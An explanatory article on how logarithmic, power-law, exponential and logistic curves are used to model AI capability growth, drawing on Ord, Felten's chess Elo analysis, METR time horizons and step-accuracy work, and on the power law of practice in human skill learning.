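# Logarithmic, power-law and exponential curves as models of intelligence growth, and the evidence from human practice

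## Logarithmic, power-law and exponential curves

In forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), a growth curve is a formula that relates a system's capability to the date or to inputs such as computing power, training data and researchers' labour. Forecasters mostly use logarithmic, power-law or exponential curves. Psychologists fit related curves to people's performance as they practise a skill, with the number of attempts as the input.

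The choice of curve matters because the inputs to AI have grown quickly. If they keep growing, intelligence could rise slowly, steadily or at an accelerating pace, depending on the curve. Researchers disagree widely about which to expect. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites two well-known pieces with very different views. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI far beyond human ability arrives within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay that expects AI to spread over decades, as earlier technologies did. Part of this dispute is about facts, and part comes from confusing two questions: how much performance a given input produces, and how performance changes over calendar time. The answers can look very different for the same technology.

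### What a doubling of the input buys

A logarithmic curve has the form y = p + q log₂ I, where I is the input and y is the output. Each doubling of the input adds the same amount, q, to the output, so going from 1 unit of input to 2 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

In a power law, y = cI^a, each doubling of the input multiplies the output by the same factor, 2^a. With an exponent of one half, that factor is about 1.41, so doubling the output requires four times the input.

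Exponential growth has the form y = c·2^(I/d). At any starting point, another d units of input double the output. Doubling the input squares the ratio y/c. For example, if the first 500 units multiply the output by 32, the next 500 multiply it by 32 again, for a total factor of 1,024.

People often say a technology gives "the same gain for every doubling". This could mean a logarithmic curve, where each doubling adds the same number of points, or a power law, where each doubling adds the same percentage, so two people who agree on the phrase may have quite different curves in mind.

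Diminishing returns means that each further unit of input adds less output than the one before. Logarithmic curves always have diminishing returns. Power laws have them when the exponent is between 0 and 1; at 1 the relation is a straight line, and above 1 each unit adds more than the last. When output grows exponentially with input, each unit always adds more than the last.

Each curve becomes a straight line on a different kind of plot. The logarithmic curve is straight when the horizontal axis has a logarithmic scale (equal distances stand for equal multiples) and the vertical axis is ordinary. The power law is straight when both axes are logarithmic, because log y = log c + a log I, and the slope of the line is the exponent a. The exponential curve is straight when the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis is ordinary, because log y rises in proportion to I.

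The meaning of a straight line on a chart therefore depends on the axes. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord raises this problem with the charts that OpenAI published with o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The charts plot accuracy on a mathematics contest for strong school pupils against computing power. The trend is nearly straight, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so accuracy grows logarithmically with computing power, and each equal gain requires multiplying the computing power by about the same factor.

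The straight-line test works only for the bare formulas. Many quantities fall towards a floor above zero, as in y = E + cI^(−a). The constant E then bends the line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, even though y − E follows an exact power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a study of how the prediction error of neural networks falls with their size and training data, also warns that fitting a power law is not, in general, the same as fitting a line on such a plot.

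### The two senses of "exponential"

"Exponential" can describe two curves with nearly opposite shapes. In exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor at each step, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. In an exponential approach, a quantity moves towards a limit and closes the same fraction of the remaining gap at each step. For example, a learner who starts at 0 on a test with a maximum score of 100 and closes half the gap in each session would score 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75, with each gain half the size of the one before.

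The formula is y = L − Ge^(−cI), where L is the limit and G is the initial gap between y and L. The gap shrinks exponentially, so a plot of log(L − y) against I is a straight line. Psychologists who study practice use "exponential" in this sense, for learning that slows down, whereas technology forecasters usually use it for progress that does not slow down.

The scaling-law study just mentioned gives a clear example of the second sense. To check its power law, it also fitted an "exponential" of the form a + be^(−cx), which approaches a limit, so both curves describe an error that declines and levels off. An exponential approach closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap with each equal step of input, whereas a power-law approach does so only with each doubling, so its slow improvement lasts much longer. When the researchers varied the amount of training data and held the size of the network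 fixed, the best power-law fits had mean squared errors 50 to 100 times smaller than the best exponential fits.

A logistic curve contains both senses. It is S-shaped: it starts almost as exponential growth, and it ends as an exponential approach to a ceiling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as an equation for the speed at which a capability A changes:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

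The first term alone would give exponential growth at the rate k. The second term slows growth, only slightly at first, and stops it when A reaches the ceiling K. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, k(1 − A/K), which is 99% of k when A is at 1% of the ceiling and still 90% of k at 10%. A logistic curve takes only about 4% longer than an exponential to climb from 1% of its ceiling to 10%, so a forecaster who sees only that stretch has very little evidence for telling the two apart. The next fivefold rise, to half the ceiling, takes about 37% longer than the exponential would.

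### A worked example

Let the input rise from 1 to 1,024, which takes ten doublings, and compare three invented curves.

| Input I | Doublings so far | 10 log₂ I | I^0.5 | 2^(I/100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 4 | 40 | 4.0 | 1.12 |
| 64 | 6 | 60 | 8.0 | 1.56 |
| 256 | 8 | 80 | 16.0 | 5.90 |
| 512 | 9 | 90 | 22.6 | 34.8 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 100 | 32.0 | 1,209 |

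Over the first six doublings of the input, the exponential grows the least of the three curves. It overtakes the power law at an input of about 440 and the logarithmic curve at about 655, and the tenth doubling alone multiplies its value by almost 35.

The logarithmic curve leads for most of the table only because it is multiplied by 10. The power law overtakes it between the fourteenth and fifteenth doublings, at an input of roughly 20,000. The form of the curves determines which is eventually ahead, whatever the constants, but the crossover can lie well outside anyone's data.

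Both of these slower curves have steep diminishing returns, and by the end of the table one more unit adds nearly the same amount on each. The step from 1 unit to 2 adds 10 points on the logarithmic curve and 0.41 on the power law, while the step from 1,023 to 1,024 adds about 0.014 and 0.016.

### From input to calendar time

If the input doubles every year, then I = 2^t after t years. The logarithmic curve becomes 10t, a straight line that gains ten points every year. The power law becomes 2^(t/2), which is exponential growth of 41% a year. The exponential becomes 2^(2^t/100), which is doubly exponential because its exponent also grows exponentially. Its output multiplies by 35 in the tenth year and by 1,209 in the eleventh.

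So diminishing returns to input are compatible with either steady or exponential growth over time. Concluding that progress will slow requires a premise about how fast the input grows, as well as evidence that each extra unit of computing power yields less. If the input rose by a constant 100 units a year instead of doubling, the logarithmic curve would gain only 1.5 points in the tenth year, and the power law would grow as the square root of time. If the input grew doubly exponentially, even the logarithmic curve would grow exponentially.

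Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, composed curves in this way in *Three Observations*, a post of February 2025. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop. Together, these premises imply that intelligence rises linearly over time. He justified the investment with a third curve, from intelligence to economic value, which he called super-exponential (its percentage growth rate keeps rising). The post gives no data for these claims and no scale for measuring intelligence, even though changing the output scale can turn one of these curves into another.

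Computer chess is an older example with a measured record. In a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ed Felten noted that chess programs' Elo ratings had risen almost linearly for more than 30 years, while computing capacity grew exponentially. On the Elo scale, a given difference in rating always corresponds to the same odds of winning. Felten also pointed out that exponential growth can be slow. A savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially, but too slowly to be called an explosion.

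The best-known example of a power law is the cost of manufactured goods. Wright's law holds that the unit cost of a product falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles, while Moore's law, in its general form, holds that cost falls exponentially with time. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that both can hold if cumulative production grows exponentially. For example, if a product's cost drops 20% with each doubling and cumulative production doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 10.6% a year. A chart of cost against time then shows an exponential decline, even though cost follows a power law in cumulative production.

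Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, express this as an identity. If ω is the slope of log cost against log production, and log production grows at a constant rate r, then log cost changes at the rate μ = ωr. They call the two laws "observationally equivalent" under that condition, a point they credit to Devendra Sahal (1979). Across 51 products and technologies, the two methods forecast about equally well, because production of many of them grew close to exponentially.

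The equivalence fails when somebody changes the rate of production. Under Wright's law, if production causes the fall in cost, doubling output sooner lowers cost sooner, whereas a pure time trend would continue unchanged. This causal reading is open to challenge. Lafond and colleagues cite work on fields where costs fell exponentially although experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially.

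In all of the above, the input comes from outside the system. If AI systems help build their successors, output feeds back into input and the growth equations change.

### Small exponents and short records

A power law with a small exponent is hard to tell from a logarithmic curve. Write C for computing power relative to its starting level. Then

C^a = e^(a ln C) = 1 + a ln C + (a ln C)²/2 + …

and when a ln C is small, the terms after the second hardly matter. What remains, 1 + a ln C, is a logarithmic curve.

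With an exponent of 0.05, each doubling of C raises the output by about 3.5%. Over ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold range, the output rises from 1 to 1.41 and the gain per doubling rises from 0.035 to 0.048, whereas on a logarithmic curve the gain would be constant. A logarithmic curve drawn through the two end points stays within about 1.5% of the power law, a difference that measurement noise of a few per cent would hide. With an exponent of 0.5, the approximation 1 + 0.5 ln C fails badly over the same range, giving 4.5 at the upper end, where the true value is 32.

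If the input doubles every year, the power law with exponent 0.05 grows exponentially at 3.5% a year, while its logarithmic approximation grows in a straight line. From a starting value of 1, they reach 1.41 and 1.35 after ten years, and 4.0 and 2.4 after forty. Forty doublings would multiply the input by a trillion, though, and few technologies get that far. For most practical forecasts, the choice between a logarithm and a power law matters less than the size of the exponent and how long the doublings can last.

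A short record makes it even harder to choose between the curves, and it makes a forecast uncertain even when the curve has the right form. For a quantity whose logarithm drifts at a constant average rate with random shocks, Lafond and colleagues give the expected squared forecast error as K²(τ + τ²/m), where K² is the variance of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly growth rates in the record. With five growth rates and a ten-year forecast, the two terms in brackets are 10 and 20, so two thirds of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the average rate, even assuming the curve is of the right kind. Adding parameters for a floor or a ceiling may not help, because extra parameters often make forecasts worse when the record is short.

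METR, a research non-profit, tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that a system completes half the time. It fitted an exponential trend to the leading models and reported that the trend explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) took 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and fitted an S-curve, in which growth was fastest in June 2025 and then slowed. The S-curve had a far lower squared error than METR's exponential, but the comparison is not like for like, because the S-curve was fitted to minimise error in the horizon itself and the exponential to minimise error in its logarithm. Ge, Bastani and Bastani concede that data alone cannot rule out either shape. Nguyen and Fithian, whose series continues to May 2026, still describe the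 growth as exponential.

When input and calendar time both rise smoothly, more points of the same kind help only slowly to separate their effects. Lafond and colleagues show that, if Wright's law is correct, its slope can be estimated most precisely when production has grown unevenly, because cost can then track production rather than time. In their data, production mostly grew too smoothly for that.

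## How the choice of scale changes the curve

Cost and computing power have accepted units, such as dollars and operations per second, but intelligence has no agreed unit. Ord describes two difficulties. First, researchers disagree about what intelligence is. Many treat it as performance across a wide range of tasks, whereas the AI researcher François Chollet argues that it is the efficiency with which a system learns new abilities. Second, even if everyone agreed on a ranking of all AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not determine what number to assign each system.

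If three systems are released a year apart and each is better than the last, scores of 1, 2 and 3 match their ranking, and so do scores of 10, 100 and 1,000. The same progress is linear on the first scale and exponential on the second.

The three invented curves in the example above are also rescalings of one another. If y is the value in the logarithmic column, 2^(y/20) reproduces the power-law column exactly (when y is 100, it gives 2⁵, or 32). Using 2^(y/5) instead gives the square of the input, and on that scale each extra unit of input adds more than the last. Rescaling can therefore create or remove diminishing returns without changing how the systems rank.

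Calling growth linear requires a scale on which equal differences mean equal amounts, such as Celsius. Calling it exponential also requires a true zero, because percentages depend on where the zero lies. Celsius has no true zero, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that growth in intelligence may look exponential on one measure and linear on another, so a prediction of runaway growth may depend on the choice of measure. The same objection applies to predictions of a slowdown.

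### Chess ratings as a logarithm

Chess is a useful test case because Elo ratings have a precise meaning. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A 100-point gap gives an expected score of about 64%, or odds of 1.78 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78, so a 400-point gap gives odds of 10 to 1.

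An Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other.

In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten wrote that chess programs had historically gained about 50 Elo points a year. The table compares an idealised program that gains exactly 50 points a year with an opponent whose strength never changes.

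| Year | Elo difference | Odds against the opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 8 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 16 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 24 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 32 | +800 | 100 | 99% |

The three columns describe the same games on different scales. The rating rises in a straight line. The odds grow exponentially, by a third each year, and double about every 2.4 years. The expected score follows a logistic curve, which is steepest when the two players are equal.

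Felten reads the record as linear. In his earlier Princeton CITP post, he called Elo the natural measure of chess skill and suggested that designing better machines may be like chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence bring only linear gains in its ability to design other machines. If intelligence then rose at a speed proportional to its own logarithm, it would grow roughly as T log T over a time T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

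Some readers objected that linear growth in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. Felten replied by defining "ExpElo", the exponential of a player's Elo rating. He granted that the two systems make identical predictions and are equally sound mathematically. He still preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it for rating human players long before this dispute over AI progress, and because the U.S. Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 Elo points wide.

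Ord generalizes the readers' objection. Papers that contrast "linear" progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere could equally report that chess programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent are growing exponentially. He doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is more natural.

Ord's argument is stronger. The federation's classes show that equal Elo steps are convenient for sorting human players, but they are weak evidence that each step represents an equal amount of intelligence. Felten's wider conclusion also depends on the scale. Exponentiating T log T gives T^T, whose percentage growth rate keeps rising, so a path that is barely faster than linear on his scale is super-exponential on the exponentiated one. The path doesn't become infinite at a finite date on either scale, so that part of his case is unaffected.

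When another reader commented that only the ordering of players is real, Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess. But he maintained that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

Felten's argument for a ceiling in chess depends less on the scale, because a finite ceiling in Elo is also a finite ceiling in ExpElo. Every position has at least one best move. A program that played perfectly in half its games and made one inferior move in each of the others would score at least 25% against a perfect opponent, which puts it no more than about 200 Elo points below perfection. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that suggested a rating of about 3600 for perfect play. The best programs of January 2018 were rated around 3400 to 3500, so he expected their ratings to level off within a few years.

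### Step accuracy and task length

Error rates, Felten's example of a natural measure, raise the same problem. Suppose a task has n steps, the system succeeds at each with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then pⁿ, so the system completes a task half the time when the number of steps is n = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

| Success per step | Error rate per step | Steps completed half the time |
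|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 6.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it increases task length by more than 600 steps. If the error rate falls tenfold every few years, accuracy approaches 100% exponentially while task length grows exponentially, so the same progress is "exponential" in both senses described earlier.

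Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that benchmarks made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. They calculate that if task length starts at one step and doubles every period, the accuracy needed rises from 50% to 70.7%, 84.1%, 91.7% and 95.8%, with smaller gains each time.

They describe the resulting gains in length as exponential, but the formula alone does not imply that. At high accuracy, task length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Growth over time or with computing power therefore depends on how fast the error rate falls. If, for example, each tenfold increase in computing power halves the error rate, it only doubles task length, which is still a steeply diminishing return.

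The formula also assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with an exercise that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, it gets one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Each step consists of one lookup and one addition.

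In the first experiment, each turn contained one word, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers tested seven openly available models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a flawless record within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give a 50% chance of a flawless record over 15 turns, so first-step accuracy predicted later accuracy poorly. Larger models lasted much longer, but the researchers chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in a family.

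Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own mistakes. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect when the record was clean but still got worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

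Another experiment measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.99% per step and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about 99.95%. The gap between these two models is 0.04 percentage points when measured by accuracy per step, and a factor of five when measured by the number of steps.

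Sinha and colleagues say that improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where steps vary in difficulty and several plans may be correct. A model could in principle add the numbers in parallel rather than through a long chain of dependent steps. A second version of the task used matrix multiplication, which is harder to do in parallel, and gave similar results.

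The larger difference is that the exercise counts any mistake as a failure, whereas people doing ordinary work notice and fix many of theirs. Under the formula, a system that fixed nine out of ten of its errors would complete tasks about ten times as long, even if it made errors just as often. Step accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for predicting the length of real tasks a system can complete.

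### What survives a change of scale

Some statements hold on every scale that ranks systems in the same order. The date on which a program first beats the world chess champion does not depend on how anyone scores chess, and if new systems stop outranking old ones, growth stops on every such scale.

Taking the logarithm of a quantity can change whether its curve speeds up or slows down. Ord gives the example of a score that rises as t¹⁰, where t is time. The score accelerates steeply, but its logarithm rises as 10 log t, which slows down throughout. Whether growth is super-exponential also depends on the scale. The logarithm of a quantity that grows doubly exponentially grows only exponentially, and taking the logarithm again gives a straight line.

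Singular growth, in which a quantity exceeds every finite level before some finite date, is more robust to a change of scale than super-exponential growth. Ord calls two measures "similar" when growth without bound in either one implies growth without bound in the other. Elo and Bradley–Terry strength are similar, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. If one passed every finite level before a certain date, the other would too. A forecaster therefore has to choose between a score and its logarithm to say whether growth is super-exponential, but not to say whether it is singular.

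Step accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but task length has no upper limit. Suppose a system's error rate per step starts at 10% and falls by one percentage point a year, so that its accuracy rises steadily from 90% to 100% over ten years. The task length it completes half the time is 6.6 steps at the start, 13.5 after five years and 69 after nine, and it grows without limit during the tenth year as the error rate approaches zero.

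Ord's own example uses the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. This goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100%. Few real systems become perfectly reliable, but the idea is not paradoxical. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way something is measured. Early descriptions of black holes contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their coordinates.

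He adds that METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or from few examples.

### Reasons for preferring one scale

A ranking alone is not enough to justify choosing one scale over another. One way to choose a scale is to tie capability to something people already count, such as money, working time or research output.

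Economic value has a unit and a true zero. Sinha and colleagues suggest that value is linked to task length, because employers often pay people for their time. Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, starts from a similar point but reaches a very different curve. He assumes that a machine's error rate falls exponentially and that a right answer is worth more than a wrong one. Value stays flat while people make fewer errors than the machine, turns sharply upward when the machine overtakes them, and levels off as errors become rare. If a right answer is worth a dollar, a wrong one is worth nothing, and people are wrong 5% of the time, even a perfect machine can raise the average value of a decision only from 95 cents to a dollar.

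Felten expects reality to be somewhat better than this, since more accurate answers may make other tasks possible and people may use more answers. His curve still contrasts with Altman's claim that value rises super-exponentially with intelligence. The objection to using value as a scale is that it also depends on factors outside the system. For example, a cheaper rival could halve a system's market value without making the system less capable.

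Human working time, the basis of METR's time horizon, is easier to interpret and less affected by market prices. But a task has no fixed duration, because an expert may finish in an hour what takes a beginner a month. On this scale, moving from four-hour to eight-hour tasks also counts as the same amount of progress as everything up to four hours, and the next doubling counts as twice that amount. Anyone who finds that implausible can take the logarithm of the horizon, which turns an exponential trend into a linear one.

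The most relevant scale for judging whether AI will speed up its own development is a system's power to do research. Ord notes that recent models of this process often measure computational efficiency. If a new system does the same work with half the computing power, the same machines can run twice as many copies of it, so doubling capability means doubling the amount of AI labour.

Ord objects that such models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour but do not model the growth of intelligence itself. Many copies of a system may all fail at the same problem. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord thinks it is unclear whether current methods could succeed on tasks without such a check, even with unlimited computing power.

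## The power law of practice in human skill

Studies of human practice avoid much of the scale problem because most of them measure time. Seconds have an agreed size and a true zero, so halving the time a task takes has a definite meaning. The input is also easy to measure, by counting the times the learner has done the task, which psychologists call trials.

The power law of practice is the claim that the time a task takes falls as a power of the number of trials. For years, many psychologists expected any serious theory of skill to reproduce it.

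### How researchers found the law

In 1926 Snoddy studied mirror tracing, in which people trace a shape they can see only in a mirror. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019), in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, credit him with the first power-law relation for practice, but point out that he used an error score rather than time. The Dutch researcher de Jong showed the pattern for time in 1957. When he plotted the logarithm of the time per work cycle against the logarithm of the number of cycles, the points fell close to a straight line.

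Two years later the British psychologist Crossman proposed calling this "de Jong's law", but later writers mostly credited Crossman. His best-known data came from a cigar factory. Rosenbaum and Janczyk traced the data to ten women who operated cigar-making machines, though some popular retellings describe a single cigar roller in Cuba. The women's experience varied widely, and the most practised had made more than ten million cigars. Time per cigar followed a power law, and it was still falling very slightly even after ten million cigars.

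That is far more practice than any laboratory could arrange. But the ten women differed in experience, so the curve partly compares different people rather than following one worker through her career. If slower workers tended to leave sooner, their departure would explain some of the apparent improvement. Crossman's other examples are less prone to this problem. He collected other researchers' results on card sorting, adding digits, learning mazes, operating a lathe and crossing out every letter e in nonsense French, and found nearly straight lines on the same kind of plot.

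In 1963 Seibel recorded an unusually long run of practice on a laboratory task. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, describe the apparatus as a row of ten lights with a button for each. On every trial some of the lights came on, and the learner had to press the matching buttons. Seibel used all 1,023 patterns with at least one light on. The record covers 76,725 trials, enough for each pattern to appear 75 times. Reaction times again followed a power law.

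### The practice formula

The general form of the law is

T = A + B(N + E)^(−b)

where T is the time taken on trial N. Roessingh and Hilburn (2000), in *The Power Law of Practice in adaptive training applications*, explain what each of the other terms means. A is the floor, the time the task would still take after unlimited practice. B is the range of improvement, the part of the time that practice can remove. E stands for earlier practice, counted in trials, for learners who already know a similar skill. The exponent b sets the rate of improvement.

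In the simplest version, A and E are both zero. If the first trial takes 10 seconds and b is 0.4, then T = 10N^(−0.4). The table compares this curve with one that has a floor of half a second and one for a learner with 100 earlier trials.

| Trial N | 10N^(−0.4) | 0.5 + 9.5N^(−0.4) | 10(N + 100)^(−0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 10 s | 1.6 s |
| 10 | 4.0 s | 4.3 s | 1.5 s |
| 100 | 1.6 s | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |
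| 1,000 | 0.63 s | 1.1 s | 0.61 s |
| 10,000 | 0.25 s | 0.74 s | 0.25 s |

On the simple curve, each doubling of N cuts the time by 24%, and halving the time requires about 5.7 times as many trials. The returns diminish steeply. The time per trial falls by 6.0 seconds over the nine trials after the first, by another 2.4 seconds over the next 90, and by less than one second over the next 900.

On a plot with two logarithmic axes, the floor flattens the right end of the line, and earlier practice flattens the left end. Someone who improves slowly at first may therefore be a slow learner or have practiced before, and a short record may not be enough to tell which.

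Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999), in *Practice and Retention*, give a fit with a floor. Participants memorised facts about when people had practised various sports. One fact gave the times for skydiving as 5 p.m. on Saturday and 4 p.m. on Monday. Each fact followed a rule, in this case two days later and one hour earlier. The participants then applied the rules to new days and times by clicking on a screen. They practised for four days, completing 32 blocks a day, and each block tested every item once. The fitted curve was

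T = 3.38 + 23.59n^(−0.41) seconds

where n is the number of blocks. It gives 27.0 seconds for the first block, 12.6 for the tenth and 6.6 for the last, the 128th. By then the floor makes up just over half of the remaining time. This floor has a physical basis, since even somebody who knows the answer at once still has to move the mouse and click.

The curve, together with a similar one for simple recall of the facts, explained 96.6% of the variation in average times. But it did not account for people starting each day slower than they had finished the day before, then making up most of the loss within a few trials.

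### Newell and Rosenbloom's survey

In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 15 experiments. The tasks ranged from motor skills and simple perceptual decisions to complex routines and problem solving, and included Seibel's lights and a solitaire card game. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Newell and Rosenbloom averaged each data set across its learners and compared how well different functions fitted. The power function fitted the data better than the exponential in all 15 experiments.

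"Exponential" here means an exponential approach to the floor, T = A + Be^(−bN). The hyperbola, a third candidate, is the power function with b = 1, so each doubling of N halves the time above the floor for a learner with no earlier practice.

Exponential and power curves can agree early and then separate quickly. An exponential with no floor that passes through 10 seconds at trial 1 and 4.0 seconds at trial 10 would reach 0.0004 seconds by trial 100, while a power function through the same two points would give 1.6 seconds. An exponential therefore needs a floor to fit most practice data, and it predicts almost no further improvement once it nears that floor.

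Roessingh and Hilburn report that the simple power law usually accounted for 90% to 100% of the variation in the survey's data sets, with exponents between 0 and 1. In a 1963 visual-search experiment, the exponent was 0.81 and the fit explained 97.3% of the variation. With that exponent, each doubling of practice cuts the time by 43%, compared with 24% when the exponent is 0.4. So even if the form of the law is general, nobody can predict from it alone how quickly people will improve at a new task.

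Rosenbloom and Newell claimed that the law "holds over the full range of human tasks". They called it ubiquitous because the same form appeared in skills with little else in common, and they argued that one mechanism must produce it in all of them. They proposed chunking, the grouping of familiar patterns into larger units.

The power law fit better in all fifteen comparisons, which is strong evidence about averaged practice curves but much weaker evidence about individuals. Averaging the exponential curves of learners who improve at different rates can produce a curve that looks like a power law. Anderson and colleagues also cite Heathcote and Mewhort's 1995 objection that most power-law fits had left out the floor, and that exponentials might fit better once researchers included it.

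Roessingh and Hilburn doubt the near-perfect fits for another reason. They think Newell and Rosenbloom probably took logarithms of the times and trial numbers, fitted a straight line, and measured the fit on that scale. Suppose the curve predicts 50 seconds and two trials take 75 and 25. Both miss by 25 seconds, but in base-10 logarithms the slow trial misses by 0.18 and the fast one by 0.30. The line that best fits the logarithms may therefore differ from the curve that best fits the seconds. The same problem arises in comparing METR's trend with its critics' S-curve, because the two were fitted by minimising different kinds of error.

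Taking logarithms can still be justified. Evans and colleagues note that the variability of response times shrinks roughly in proportion to their average. A fit in plain seconds therefore gives too much weight to the slow, erratic trials at the start, which logarithms help to correct. Roessingh and Hilburn make a stronger point when they warn that a high percentage does not guarantee accurate prediction. An error of only 0.1 in a base-10 logarithm is an error of about 26% in the time.

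### Trials and hours of practice

Learners fit more trials into each hour as they speed up, so the practice curve changes shape when plotted against practice time instead of trials. Roessingh and Hilburn also make this conversion.

Take the simple law T = BN^(−b), with b below 1, and suppose the learner practises without a break. For a large number of trials, the total time spent is approximately

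t = BN^(1−b)/(1 − b)

and the learner's speed, in trials per second, is N^b/B. Combining the two shows that speed rises in proportion to t^(b/(1−b)).

In the example with b = 0.4, speed rises as the two-thirds power of practice time. The first 100 trials take about 4.2 minutes in total, and the first 1,000 take about 17. Ten times as many trials therefore take only about four times as long, while speed rises 2.5-fold. Returns per minute still diminish, but less steeply than returns per trial.

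At an exponent of b = 0.5, speed rises linearly with practice time, so the diminishing returns disappear. At 0.81, the exponent from the visual-search experiment, speed would rise as roughly the fourth power of practice time. At 1, where the power law is a hyperbola, speed would grow exponentially. With any exponent above 1, the learner would complete infinitely many trials in a finite time, which is singular growth.

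Real learners can't sustain any of this for long, because they tire and forget, and because a floor of A seconds per trial caps their speed at 1/A trials per second, however large b is. But early in practice, while most of the time per trial can still be removed, the same record can have diminishing returns per trial and constant or increasing returns per hour. Anyone who claims that practice brings smaller and smaller gains therefore has to specify whether they are measuring practice in trials or hours.

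### Accuracy, scores and complex skills

Anderson and colleagues say that power functions may also describe other measures, but that the evidence is best for time. The formula applies to time only if the task stays the same, the required accuracy is fixed and the learner sets the pace. A pilot flying a standard circuit around an airfield must follow instructions from air traffic control, so the duration of the circuit is almost useless as a measure of the pilot's skill. Rosenbaum and Janczyk give the example of a violinist who practises a slow movement for years without trying to play it faster.

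Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a power law could apply to the error rate but not to accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that a learner's error rate starts at 10% on the first trial and falls in proportion to N^(−0.4), where N is the trial number. After 10, 100 and 1,000 trials, the error rate would be 4.0%, 1.6% and 0.63%, and accuracy would have risen from 90% to 99.4%. By the step-accuracy formula discussed earlier, the length of task that the learner completes without error half the time would rise from 6.6 steps to about 110. That length would grow roughly as N^0.4, so each trial would add less than the one before.

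Scores may have no obvious ceiling. In a memory experiment around 1980, one volunteer raised the number of digits he could repeat from 7 to 80 with about 250 hours of practice. Chess ratings can also keep rising, but a power law in playing strength would appear as a logarithmic curve on the Elo scale. If a player's Bradley–Terry strength grew as N^0.4, where N is the number of games played, the rating would gain 48 points with each doubling of N. The timing experiments cannot establish whether real players improve this way, because chess is not a fixed task and opponents vary.

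Most laboratory studies also end long before anyone masters a complex skill. Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, estimates that any significant cognitive skill takes at least 100 hours to learn to a reasonable standard, and that a first language takes tens of thousands. He adds that improvement in the last stage of learning often continues indefinitely, which is more consistent with the cigar makers' record than with an early ceiling.

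Long records of real work show similar curves. Rosenbaum and Janczyk cite a 1992 study by Ohlsson in which the time Isaac Asimov took to write a book fell as a power of the number he had written. The result is striking because writing a new book is hardly repeating a fixed task. But it comes from one exceptionally productive author, and other writers may not speed up in the same way.

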